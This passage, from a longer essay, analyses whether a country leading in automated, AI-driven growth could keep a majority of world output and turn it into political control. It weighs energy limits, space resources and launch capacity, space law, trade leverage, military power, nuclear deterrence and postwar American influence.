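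| 3 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 384 | 73% |
| 11 | 1,024 | 768 | 57% |
| 12 | 1,024 | 1,536 | 40% |
| 13 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 25% |

The leader holds a majority for almost ten years, then loses it about 17 months after its own growth stops. A higher ceiling would make the majority last longer, but the leader's share would still end at 25 percent.

On Earth, the limit on energy use might not be far away. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that humans use energy at about 0.01 percent of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to Earth. Using all of that sunlight would allow energy use to double about 13 times, which would take about 13 years if it doubled every year. Nuclear fusion would not raise the limit much, because all the energy people use ends up as heat. Fusion plants that produced half as much power as Earth receives from the Sun would warm the planet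 by tens of degrees.

The leader's share would not fall just because technology stopped improving. In Binder's calculation, output doubles about every year even though technology never improves. Two countries with the same unchanging technology could therefore keep an 8 to 3 ratio of output for as long as both could expand. The leader's share falls only when it runs short of something it can't make, such as land or sunlight, while the others still have room to grow.

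### What could stop followers from catching up

Followers might never get the leader's best technology. To keep half of world output with a quarter of the world's resources, the leader would have to produce three times as much per unit of resources as everyone else.

The leader would find it harder to rely on secrecy after technology stops improving. While technology is improving quickly, a secret needs to last only until a newer invention replaces it. Without newer inventions, the leader would have to keep its secrets forever. Followers could also make the same discoveries themselves.

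In some fields, physics limits how far ahead the leader could get. Good solar panels turn about a quarter of the sunlight into electricity, and no panel could turn more than about 90 percent. A leader with perfect panels would therefore get less than four times as much electricity from the same sunlight as a follower using today's technology. Computer chips are much further from their physical limits, so a leader with better chips could do far more computing with the same electricity.

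Followers could take longer to catch up if they save less than the leader. In Binder's estimates, an economy doubles every year if it reinvests all of its output and every 20 months if it reinvests half. If the followers in the example reinvested half while the leader reinvested everything, the leader would keep its majority until year 17 instead of year 11. Forethought worries that authoritarian countries could gain power this way by sustaining higher saving rates than democracies. But a country that saves less would still reach the ceiling eventually.

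The leader could also buy resources abroad. If nearly all income went to the owners of resources, a leader with a quarter of the world's resources could receive half of world income by owning a third of everyone else's. This would not raise its share of world output.

The high seas, which lie beyond any country's waters and have no owner, cover about 45 percent of Earth's surface. A leader that had a quarter of the remaining surface and filled the high seas with solar farms would control 59 percent of the planet's surface. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea bars countries from claiming sovereignty there, but it lets them build installations if they give due regard to other users. Storms and the distance from customers would make these farms expensive, and other countries would probably object long before the farms covered an ocean.

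### The argument from space resources

Davidson's second argument for lasting dominance starts from the much larger supply of energy in space. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Solar collectors orbiting as close to the Sun as Mercury would need to cover about twice the area of the United States to receive as much sunlight as the whole Earth. A country that controlled most of the Sun's output would have so much energy that its share of the Earth's resources would hardly matter.

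Davidson suggests that countries might take space resources in proportion to their output. This would not increase the leader's share, but it could make a temporary lead permanent. His bolder claim is that the leader might take nearly everything, even if it had only 60 percent of world output when the race for those resources began. He considers this plausible but does not try to settle it.

The table applies both claims to the leader that starts with 25 percent and peaks at 73 percent.

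| How countries divide the Sun's output | Leader's long-run share of output |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | 25% |
| In proportion to output at the leader's peak | 73% |
| In proportion to output after the others catch up | 25% |
| The leader takes nearly all of it | Nearly 100% |

Even the modest claim holds only if the leader secures space resources during the decade or so when it has a majority of world output. If large-scale industry in space took 30 years to build, the others would catch up on Earth before countries had divided most of those resources.

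In the online discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Davidson doubts that the leader would need space to dominate. He guesses that Earth has so much room for growth that accelerating growth would already give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. His formula for superexponential growth supports this, since an economy that starts with 60 percent of output has 98 percent after growing a hundredfold. But if the leader gained only a larger economy and not more resources, the others could still catch up once it reached the Earth's limits.

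Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites Russia as a historical parallel, saying that it expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better military technology, and remains powerful largely because of that land. But Russia took much of its territory by force. It now has about 11 percent of the world's land but only 3 to 4 percent of world output at purchasing power parity (PPP), because land has not been the main limit on production. Land and energy would matter much more if every country had the same technology and could build as many workers as it wanted.

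### How fast could industry in space grow?

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how long automated machines would take to dismantle Mercury and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. They use a tenth of the power to throw rock and metal into space, where factories take five years to turn half of it into collectors. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, so mining speeds up.

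The machines finish dismantling the planet after 31 years, removing most of the material in the last four. The collectors' total area would have to double about 55 times to surround the Sun, which implies an average doubling time of seven or eight months. This is near the fast end of Binder's estimates for industry on Earth. The calculation leaves out the time needed to build more mines and factories, so actual growth could be much slower.

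If doubling times were this short, a race for space resources could come close to winner-takes-all without anyone blocking anyone else. Suppose two countries send the same amount of equipment, but one starts earlier, and both expand until nothing is left to claim. The table shows the share claimed by the country that starts first.

| Head start in space | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 5 years |
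|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 74% | 59% | 53% |
| 3 years | 96% | 74% | 60% |
| 10 years | over 99% | 97% | 80% |

The size of a country's economy on Earth could matter less than when it starts building industry in space. If that industry doubled every eight months, a country that started three years late would have to send about 23 times as much equipment to catch up.

The evidence for such rapid growth is weak, because nobody has built a factory that can copy itself, on Earth or in space. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas for a 500-tonne machine that would take 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it would collect fuel so slowly. The host of the podcast The Great Simplification calls ambitions to mine and colonise space "fantastical" in *The Fantasy of Space Colonization* (2026). AGI would make them more realistic by removing the need to keep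 human workers alive in space, but machines would still have to cope with radiation and extreme temperatures.

### Who can get to space?

The United States has a larger lead in rocket launches than in most industries, mainly because of SpaceX. The company made 170 orbital launch attempts in 2025, about 52 percent of the world total, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026). Behind the Black, a spaceflight blog, counts 168 and says that SpaceX put more than 70 percent of all payload into orbit. China made about 90 attempts.

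SpaceX's new rocket, Starship, could increase this lead. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), it should carry 150 to 200 tonnes to low Earth orbit, compared with 45 tonnes for New Glenn, from the American company Blue Origin. China's planned Long March 9 would carry 150 tonnes, but the report puts its first flight between 2030 and 2033. By early 2026, SpaceX had flown Starship 11 times and reused a booster, but not the upper stage that reaches orbit.

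In a November 2026 podcast, Forethought discussed why Starship could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity. That is plausible if Starship flies often. If SpaceX's share is now 70 percent, all other countries and companies together put at most about 1,200 tonnes a year into orbit. Two Starship flights a day would carry about 110,000 tonnes a year, or nearly 99 percent of the total. The estimate assumes that others don't expand much in the meantime.

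China is already improving its rockets. It recovered an orbital rocket booster for the first time in the summer of 2026, and the Chinese company LandSpace recovered one a few weeks later, according to CSIS's *Space Launch Capacity and Contenders* (2026). In May, Forethought had judged that Starship's closest competitors were three to five years behind on the most important milestones. CSET's *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market* finds that China is able and willing to invest enough to create rivals to the leading American companies. The US government is also trying to expand, with a target of more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030.

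A country or company with 99 percent of launch capacity would not automatically get 99 percent of space resources, because self-copying machines would make most of their equipment from materials in space. The New Glenn rocket could carry a 500-tonne factory into orbit in 12 launches, although sending it on to an asteroid would take more fuel. If industry in space doubled every eight months, sending 99 times as much equipment as a rival would be equivalent to a 4.4-year head start. That is a big advantage, but a rival that developed self-copying machines five years earlier could overcome it.

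### Computing in orbit

Computing may be the first large industry in space. In early 2026, SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to operate up to one million data-centre satellites. Google plans to put its own AI chips into orbit, and Blue Origin has also entered the field. China has launched 12 satellites for its Three-Body Computing Constellation and has run one of Alibaba's AI models on them.

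The main attraction of putting data centres in orbit is sunlight. Forethought's report on space data centres estimates that a solar panel in the right orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. But nobody could replace broken chips, so the report assumes that a data centre in orbit would lose about 9 percent of its computing power each year. The table shows its estimates of the five-year cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, including chips.

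| Location and power supply | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Earth, electricity grid | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, own solar panels and gas | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

Launching cargo into orbit now costs about $1,500 per kilogram. Forethought expects Starship could bring this down to about $93 if SpaceX used each rocket ten times, and to $51 with 25 uses. Without transformative AI, Forethought doesn't expect orbital data centres to hold a meaningful share of computing power before 2030, though they could host much or even most new capacity during the 2030s. In its slow scenario, companies put about 4 gigawatts into orbit in 2031, whereas forecasts for new data centres on the ground come to roughly 100 gigawatts by 2030.

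These plans are only a small step towards industry that can reproduce itself. The satellites would use chips from factories on Earth, so their number could grow only as fast as people made and launched them. But the plans give SpaceX a commercial reason to build a large fleet of rockets years before anyone can mine an asteroid.

### Could early arrivals keep others out peacefully?

A first mover could occupy the best orbits. Data-centre satellites work best in a "dawn-dusk" orbit, which follows the line between day and night and keeps their solar panels in almost constant sunlight. Such orbits have limited room, and international rules for radio frequencies generally favour whoever files first. Forethought's podcast lists scarce orbits among the advantages of moving first, along with more chances to learn from mistakes.

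There is much more room farther from Earth. The solar system has more than a million known asteroids, and a rival that found one occupied could go to another. But solar collectors could eventually block one another's sunlight. If a leader surrounded the Sun with collectors at Mercury's distance, any farther out would be in shadow. The leader could leave a gap for the Earth while losing almost no energy, but its rivals would have to build closer to the Sun or go without sunlight. This probably wouldn't count as peaceful, since the leader would be taking energy that others might already be using.

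Other ways of keeping rivals on Earth clearly involve force. Forethought's podcast discusses whether the United States could use its launch lead to lock rivals out of space. It also discusses US plans to put weapons in orbit to shoot down missiles. Weapons that can destroy a missile during launch might also be able to destroy a rocket carrying mining machines.

A leader could also fill low orbits with debris that would hit other countries' rockets, but Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* finds that better shielding would make this much less effective. The essay leaves open whether there are better ways to stop launches. A leader that used them to keep its majority would be relying on coercion rather than growth.

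### What space law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the basis of space law, and the United States, China and Russia all belong to it. Article II makes outer space and celestial bodies "not subject to national appropriation", whether by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. So no country could declare Mercury its territory, even after building mines all over it. But Article I lets every country explore and use space freely, and nothing in the treaty limits how much sunlight a country may collect.

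Under Article VIII of the treaty, a country also keeps jurisdiction over objects it has registered and launched, and their owners keep their property rights. A factory on an asteroid would have no host government to tax or seize it, so a leader that moved its industry into space would avoid most of the defences available to lagging countries.

Countries disagree about whether a miner can own what it extracts in space. A 2015 American law lets US citizens own and sell resources they obtain there, but specifies that this is not a US claim of sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States introduced in 2020, state that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. More than 60 countries have signed them, but China and Russia have not.

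Space mining is usually compared to fishing, where a crew can own the fish it catches without owning the sea. The comparison works for a few tonnes of lunar ice but not for a project as large as Armstrong and Sandberg's. If a country could own everything it dug up, it could acquire all of Mercury without ever claiming it. Other governments would have a good argument that this was appropriation by "other means".

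The Artemis Accords also provide for safety zones, areas around a mine or base where others should give notice and coordinate to avoid harmful interference. The zones are meant to be temporary and must respect other countries' right of access. A leader with thousands of sites could still use the zones to keep rivals away from the most valuable places.

An older treaty, the Moon Agreement of 1979, would go much further. It calls the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and commits its members to set up an international system for sharing the benefits once mining becomes feasible. But fewer than 20 countries have joined, and none is a leading space power.

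International law would not physically stop a leader, since any member can leave the Outer Space Treaty with one year's notice and no international police force exists to enforce it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that if taking exclusive control of space resources clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. Today's disagreement about space mining makes that response less likely, because a leader could say that it was following its own law and the Artemis Accords.

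### The cost of spreading to other stars

A leader that controlled the solar system could try to claim other stars. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how much energy this would take. In their design, each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself using material from an asteroid. Launchers in the solar system accelerate the probes to 80 percent of the speed of light, and fusion rockets slow them down at their destination.

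Sending two probes to each of the 760 million galaxies within reach at that speed would take six hours of the Sun's output, even if collectors captured only a third of it and launchers wasted half of that. The time depends heavily on the weight of the self-copying machine. If it weighed 500 tonnes, like Freitas's design, the launches would take 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg chose 30 grams partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak that makes more acorns, but no engineer knows how to build such a machine.

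The low energy requirement would help followers as well as the leader. A country with 1 percent of the Sun's output could launch the same number of probes in 25 days. It could also overtake the leader with faster probes. If the leader's probes travelled at 80 percent of the speed of light and a follower launched its own three years later at 99 percent, the follower would arrive first at every star more than about 12.5 light years away. If both had equally fast probes, as they might at technological maturity, the leader would stay three years ahead.

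Forethought thinks star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, so the first to settle each one might keep it indefinitely. Being first could therefore matter a great deal to who owns most of the universe in the distant future. But settling other stars wouldn't determine who produces most of the world's output this century. They would add little to a leader's income at home, since even a message from the nearest one takes more than four years to arrive.

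### Would other countries consent?

Davidson himself raises the objection that other countries would expect a leader with 60 percent of world output to become completely dominant by taking the solar system, so they would have a strong reason to insist on a share. Forethought's podcast discusses how rivals might fight back, including by jamming and hacking satellites, aiming lasers at them from the ground and attacking launch sites. Launch sites would be particularly vulnerable because a country has only a few and can't hide them.

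Davidson replies that the leader might be able to credibly promise not to infringe on other countries' sovereignty. It could also offer them part of the gains. If the leader kept 99 percent of the Sun's output, the remaining 1 percent would give everyone else about 22 million times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A government that cared only about its citizens' material wealth would have little reason to risk a war over the rest.

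But governments also care about their relative power, and a country that accepted 1 percent would have to trust the leader not to take it back. The promise would be most credible if the other countries received their own collectors and the means to defend them. Sharing these would make the leader's control less secure, so a leader determined to dominate would be least willing to do so.

An agreement would be easier to reach early, while several countries still thought they might win the race, because each would have reason to prefer a guaranteed share to the risk of getting nothing. Forethought argues that robust agreements made far enough in advance could lead countries to cooperate more instead of racing for resources, and its podcast suggests that space could be part of a wider bargain between the United States and China. If countries agreed to divide space resources in proportion to their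 output before automation began, the leader in the example would receive 25 percent and would lose its majority when the others caught up on Earth.

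## Does a majority of world output bring lasting political control?

A country could produce most of the world's output and still be unable to tell other governments what to do. Economic size can bring influence, the ability to change another government's choices by offering it something or threatening to take something away. Control goes further, because the other government can't refuse or find a way to refuse later. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which would permit complete world domination, is a form of control.

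RAND's concept of decisive economic advantage is "not a claim about coercive dominance". Whether such an advantage would bring political or military dominance depends on institutions, deterrence and strategic choices that RAND's model leaves out.

### Dependence on trade

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how peaceful trade can give one country influence over another. Any country can threaten to stop trading, but the threat works best against a partner that would struggle to find other buyers or suppliers. By 1938, Nazi Germany was buying more than half of Bulgaria's exports. Bulgaria gained from the sales but could no longer easily risk offending its main customer.

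Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, simulate a sudden stop in trade between each of the 3,160 pairs of countries among 80 economies and estimate each side's short-run losses. In the median pair, one country's percentage loss of economic activity is more than four times the other's. The United States is the stronger side in all 79 of its relationships, and China in all but one. The main reason is size, since losing a given amount of trade hurts a big economy proportionally less than a small one, and trade deficits have little effect.

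A country can depend on its neighbour far more than the neighbour depends on it and still make its own foreign policy. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity if trade with the United States stopped, while the United States would lose about 1 percent or less. Yet Canada and Mexico both kept diplomatic relations with communist Cuba, and Canada refused to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

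A majority of world output would give a leader more power over single countries than over a united group. Suppose the leader produces 60 percent of world output and stops trading with a country that produces 1 percent. If each side loses output worth 0.1 percent of the world total, the small country loses 10 percent of its output and the leader loses 0.17 percent. If the leader instead stops trading with everyone else, and each side loses output worth 4 percent of the world total, the others lose 10 percent of their output and the leader loses almost 7 percent.

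### Control of hubs

A country can also gain influence by controlling a service that others rely on. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global networks concentrate power in a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can gather information from it or deny others access. One such hub is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to send payment instructions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States used SWIFT data to find organisations that funded terrorists, according to Lawfare. In 2012 the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks. An AI provider whose models ran businesses around the world could become a similar hub, unless its customers had good models of their own to use instead.

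Power over an input rises steeply as one country approaches full control of it, according to Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. A standard formula shows why. If a leader supplies a share s of some input and then withdraws, the cost of that input to its customers rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(1/(σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily buyers can substitute one supplier for another. The table sets σ at 3 and assumes that other suppliers could expand without raising their prices.

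| Leader's share of the supply | Cost of the input after the leader withdraws |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 1.4 times |
| 85% | 2.6 times |
| 95% | 4.5 times |
| 99% | 10 times |

A leader that made half of everything could hurt its customers but would leave them with workable alternatives. It would have more power over them if it made nearly all of one thing they couldn't do without. Clayton and colleagues find that the United States and its allies often control more than 80 or 90 percent of the international financial services that a country uses. China's power of this kind comes almost entirely from manufacturing.

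Using this power gives other countries a reason to build alternatives. In Clayton and colleagues' simplest model, every country fears pressure from the dominant one and stops using its financial services altogether, which leaves them all poorer. The dominant country does better if it commits to limiting its coercion, because others then stay in its network. Even a small alternative supplier can greatly reduce its power, as the step from 95 to 85 percent in the table shows.

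### When does an offer become a threat?

In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), the same economists analyse how much a dominant country can demand. Suppose a French bank earns €40 million a year from financing trade with Iran and €900 million from business in dollars. If the US government makes it choose, the bank will give up its Iranian business. The government could demand concessions that cost the bank up to €900 million a year, but if they cost more, the bank would rather lose its dollar business. The limit rises if the government can also threaten the bank's supply of American technology.

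In the model, the bank's compliance counts as voluntary because the bank prefers it to losing access to dollars. In ordinary language, this is coercion, because the demand leaves the bank worse off than if the US government had never made it. An American company that outbid the bank's Iranian customers would not be coercing anyone.

Aid also becomes coercive if the donor lets a country come to depend on it and then threatens to withdraw it over an unrelated dispute. But even generous aid may bring little influence because, as Frieden (2026) points out in *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics*, it has to change the recipient's domestic politics. If the army is blocking a concession, money for the civilian government may achieve nothing, while military aid conditional on the army giving way might work.

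A rich leader could also offer to buy what it wants, including territory. In 1946, when American economic dominance was near its peak, the United States offered Denmark $100 million for Greenland, and Denmark refused. Denmark had sold its Caribbean islands to the United States for $25 million three decades earlier, but that sale was coerced, because the American secretary of state had first hinted that the United States might otherwise occupy them.

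### Turning output into weapons

The strongest case that output brings control concerns military power, which Binder argues still rests on industrial capacity. An automated economy could produce more weapons than any rival without needing workers to build them, and it would need ever fewer soldiers to use them. A small country with automated industry could therefore field more firepower than a much more populous country without it. If output doubled every year, a leader with a two-year head start would have four times its rival's output. It could then spend 2 percent of its output on arms and match a rival that spent 8 percent.

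Davidson and MacAskill argue in Forethought's podcast that a country with twice its rival's GDP could be 30 years ahead in technology, enough for military dominance. The figure matches the roughly 30 years that economies have recently taken to double. In weapons technology, 30 years separates the biplanes of 1914 from the first jet fighters of 1944.

But a larger economy isn't always a more advanced one. India's output is more than twice Japan's at purchasing power parity (PPP), but its technology is not 30 years ahead of Japan's. The argument works only if the leader doubles its output through better technology, or spends much of the extra output on research. In Binder's basic calculation, technology stays fixed, so doubling output would let the leader build more weapons of the same quality.

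In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argues that power depends on net resources, meaning what a country has left after feeding, policing and caring for its people. A populous, poor country may have a large GDP but spend most of it on these needs, so GDP can overstate its power. As a rough measure of net resources, Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per person, and he finds that this predicts the winners of wars and disputes better than GDP does. In 1870, for example, China's economy was almost twice the size of Britain's, but Britain's output per person was about six times as high. Beckley's measure therefore makes Britain about three times as powerful, which fits its victories over China in the Opium Wars much better than GDP does.

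Beckley's argument weakens the case for using GDP as a guide to power, but his own measure would make an automated leader look even stronger than GDP does. If the United States produced half of world output with 4 percent of the world's people, it would have 96 percent of the total on his measure, counting everyone else as one country. That figure is probably too high, because he tested the measure on economies in which people did the work. But robots don't need schools or pensions, so a leader could probably spend more of its output on weapons than any country can today.

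### Is unused military superiority coercive?

Davidson describes outgrowing the world as a way to gain a decisive strategic advantage without aggression. The leader could get ahead that way, but its weapons would affect other governments even if it never mentioned them. Finland, for example, remained a democracy with a market economy during the Cold War, but it avoided policies that might provoke the Soviet Union, which had invaded it in 1939 and did not need to repeat the threat.

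One test for coercion is whether the weaker country would make the same choice if it were sure the stronger one would never attack. Cold War Finland, for example, would probably have been less cautious toward the Soviet Union. By this test, a country or company could reach a majority of world output without coercion, but any political control it held because others feared its weapons would be coercive, even if it never used them.

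The rise to a majority might not stay peaceful either. Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. *The War Ledger*, a study of major conflicts, finds that the danger of war is greatest when the dominant country and its main challenger grow at different rates. An industrial explosion in only one of them would be an extreme case of this difference. Rivals would have good reason to act before the leader used its new factories to make weapons.

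### Nuclear weapons and hostile populations

Nuclear deterrence depends on how much damage a country can do, not on its share of world output. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its few dozen warheads make an invasion extremely dangerous. A country that produced 90 percent of world output could still lose its largest cities to a nuclear attack.

A country with a majority of world output might use its industry to build missile defences. Suppose a rival has 50 nuclear missiles, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. Four interceptors per missile, or 200 in total, would give a 92 percent chance of stopping all of them. Against 1,500 missiles, six interceptors per missile, or 9,000 in total, would give a 91 percent chance.

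An automated economy could easily build that many interceptors, but the calculation assumes that each one succeeds or fails independently. If a decoy fools one interceptor, it will probably fool the others too. The weaker country could also deliver a bomb by ship. Better technology would therefore threaten deterrence more than more interceptors would.

Large economies have also lost wars against much smaller opponents that had no nuclear weapons. In 2020 the American economy was about a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's, but the Taliban regained power in 2021 after a twenty-year war. *The War Ledger* finds that a war's outcome depends on both how many resources a political system has and how well it can mobilise them. The Taliban could keep recruiting fighters for longer than American voters wanted to keep sending soldiers.

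An automated army might change this, since its losses would be machines. Robots could also watch and police an occupied population in far greater numbers than soldiers can. So past failures are weaker evidence about a leader with such an army, but only if that leader is willing to conquer and occupy.

### American influence after 1945

The closest historical test is the United States after the Second World War. It produced more than a quarter of world output in 1950 and was much richer than its allies, many of which needed its money. The table lists some things the United States wanted from other countries and what happened.

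| Date | American aim | Means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Britain lets holders of pounds exchange them for dollars | Condition of a $3.75 billion loan | Britain complied, then stopped after five weeks |
| 1948–49 | The Netherlands gives up Indonesia | Threat to Marshall Plan aid | Indonesia became independent |
| 1956 | Britain withdraws from the Suez Canal | Refusal to support the pound | Britain withdrew |
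| 1960s | Britain sends troops to Vietnam | Requests, alongside support for the pound | Britain refused |
| From 1962 | Cuba abandons communism | Trade embargo | Its communist government outlasted the Cold War |
| 1966 | France stays in NATO's military command | Diplomacy | France left and expelled American troops |
| 1982 | European companies stop supplying a Soviet gas pipeline | Sanctions on the companies | European governments resisted, and the sanctions ended within months |
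| 2018 | European companies leave Iran | Threatened loss of access to American finance and markets | Most large companies left |

American pressure worked best when the United States could withhold something that a country needed immediately and couldn't get elsewhere, such as dollars for Britain in 1956. It worked much less well when a government would have lost power by giving in, as in Cuba.

The results of 1982 and 2018 differ even though the American share of world output was no larger in 2018. European governments objected both times, but in 2018 the penalties covered foreign companies that might have no presence in the United States. *Networks* (2022), a blog post that quotes Farrell and Newman, attributes much of the penalties' force to the country's importance in global finance. This suggests that control of a hub can matter more than overall economic size.

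Few of these successes were complete. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) cites the political scientist David Baldwin's argument that economic pressure almost never brings full compliance, so its results should be compared with what would have happened without the pressure. Even by that more generous standard, the United States had influence over its allies but not control.

The United States' most durable gains depended on other countries' consent. Frieden argues that the postwar system served American interests but was almost certainly better for its members than what came before. The system's international institutions also reassured members by limiting how far the United States could exploit its position. Clayton and colleagues interpret this restraint as a way of keeping power, because it gave other countries less reason to become independent of the United States.

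But allies can withdraw their consent, and American troops left France when its government told them to. The Soviet Union produced only about a tenth of world output, yet it controlled its allies more tightly than the United States did, sending tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Willingness to use force explains that difference far better than economic size does.

The test has limits because the United States never produced a majority of world output and faced a rival superpower. It also chose not to use some of its advantages. For example, it was the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949, but it did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building them. A more ruthless country or company with 90 percent of world output might gain much more control.

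### What would make control permanent?

To control other countries permanently, a leader would need a lasting majority, which probably means holding most of the world's resources as well as producing most of its output. It would also need nearly complete control of something essential to other countries, and a way to stop them from developing a substitute. Countries with nuclear weapons would have to give them up, or the leader would need a reliable defence against them. Other governments are unlikely to agree to this, so the leader would almost certainly have to use or threaten force.

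The leader's domestic politics would also have to stay stable. According to Frieden, a threat of sanctions is credible only if the government can withstand pressure from people at home whom the sanctions would hurt. Binder argues that automation could weaken such pressure, because a government that no longer needed its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers could more easily ignore them. He compares such a government to rulers who live on oil revenue.

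Even a government that could ignore its citizens might change its aims. The United States helped build the postwar institutions, but according to Frieden, the Trump administration believes they don't serve American interests well enough. For control to be permanent, every later government would have to want to keep it. Davidson's scenario of a small group that seizes power and runs the state through obedient AI suggests how that could happen, but then control would come from a coup as well as from economic growth.
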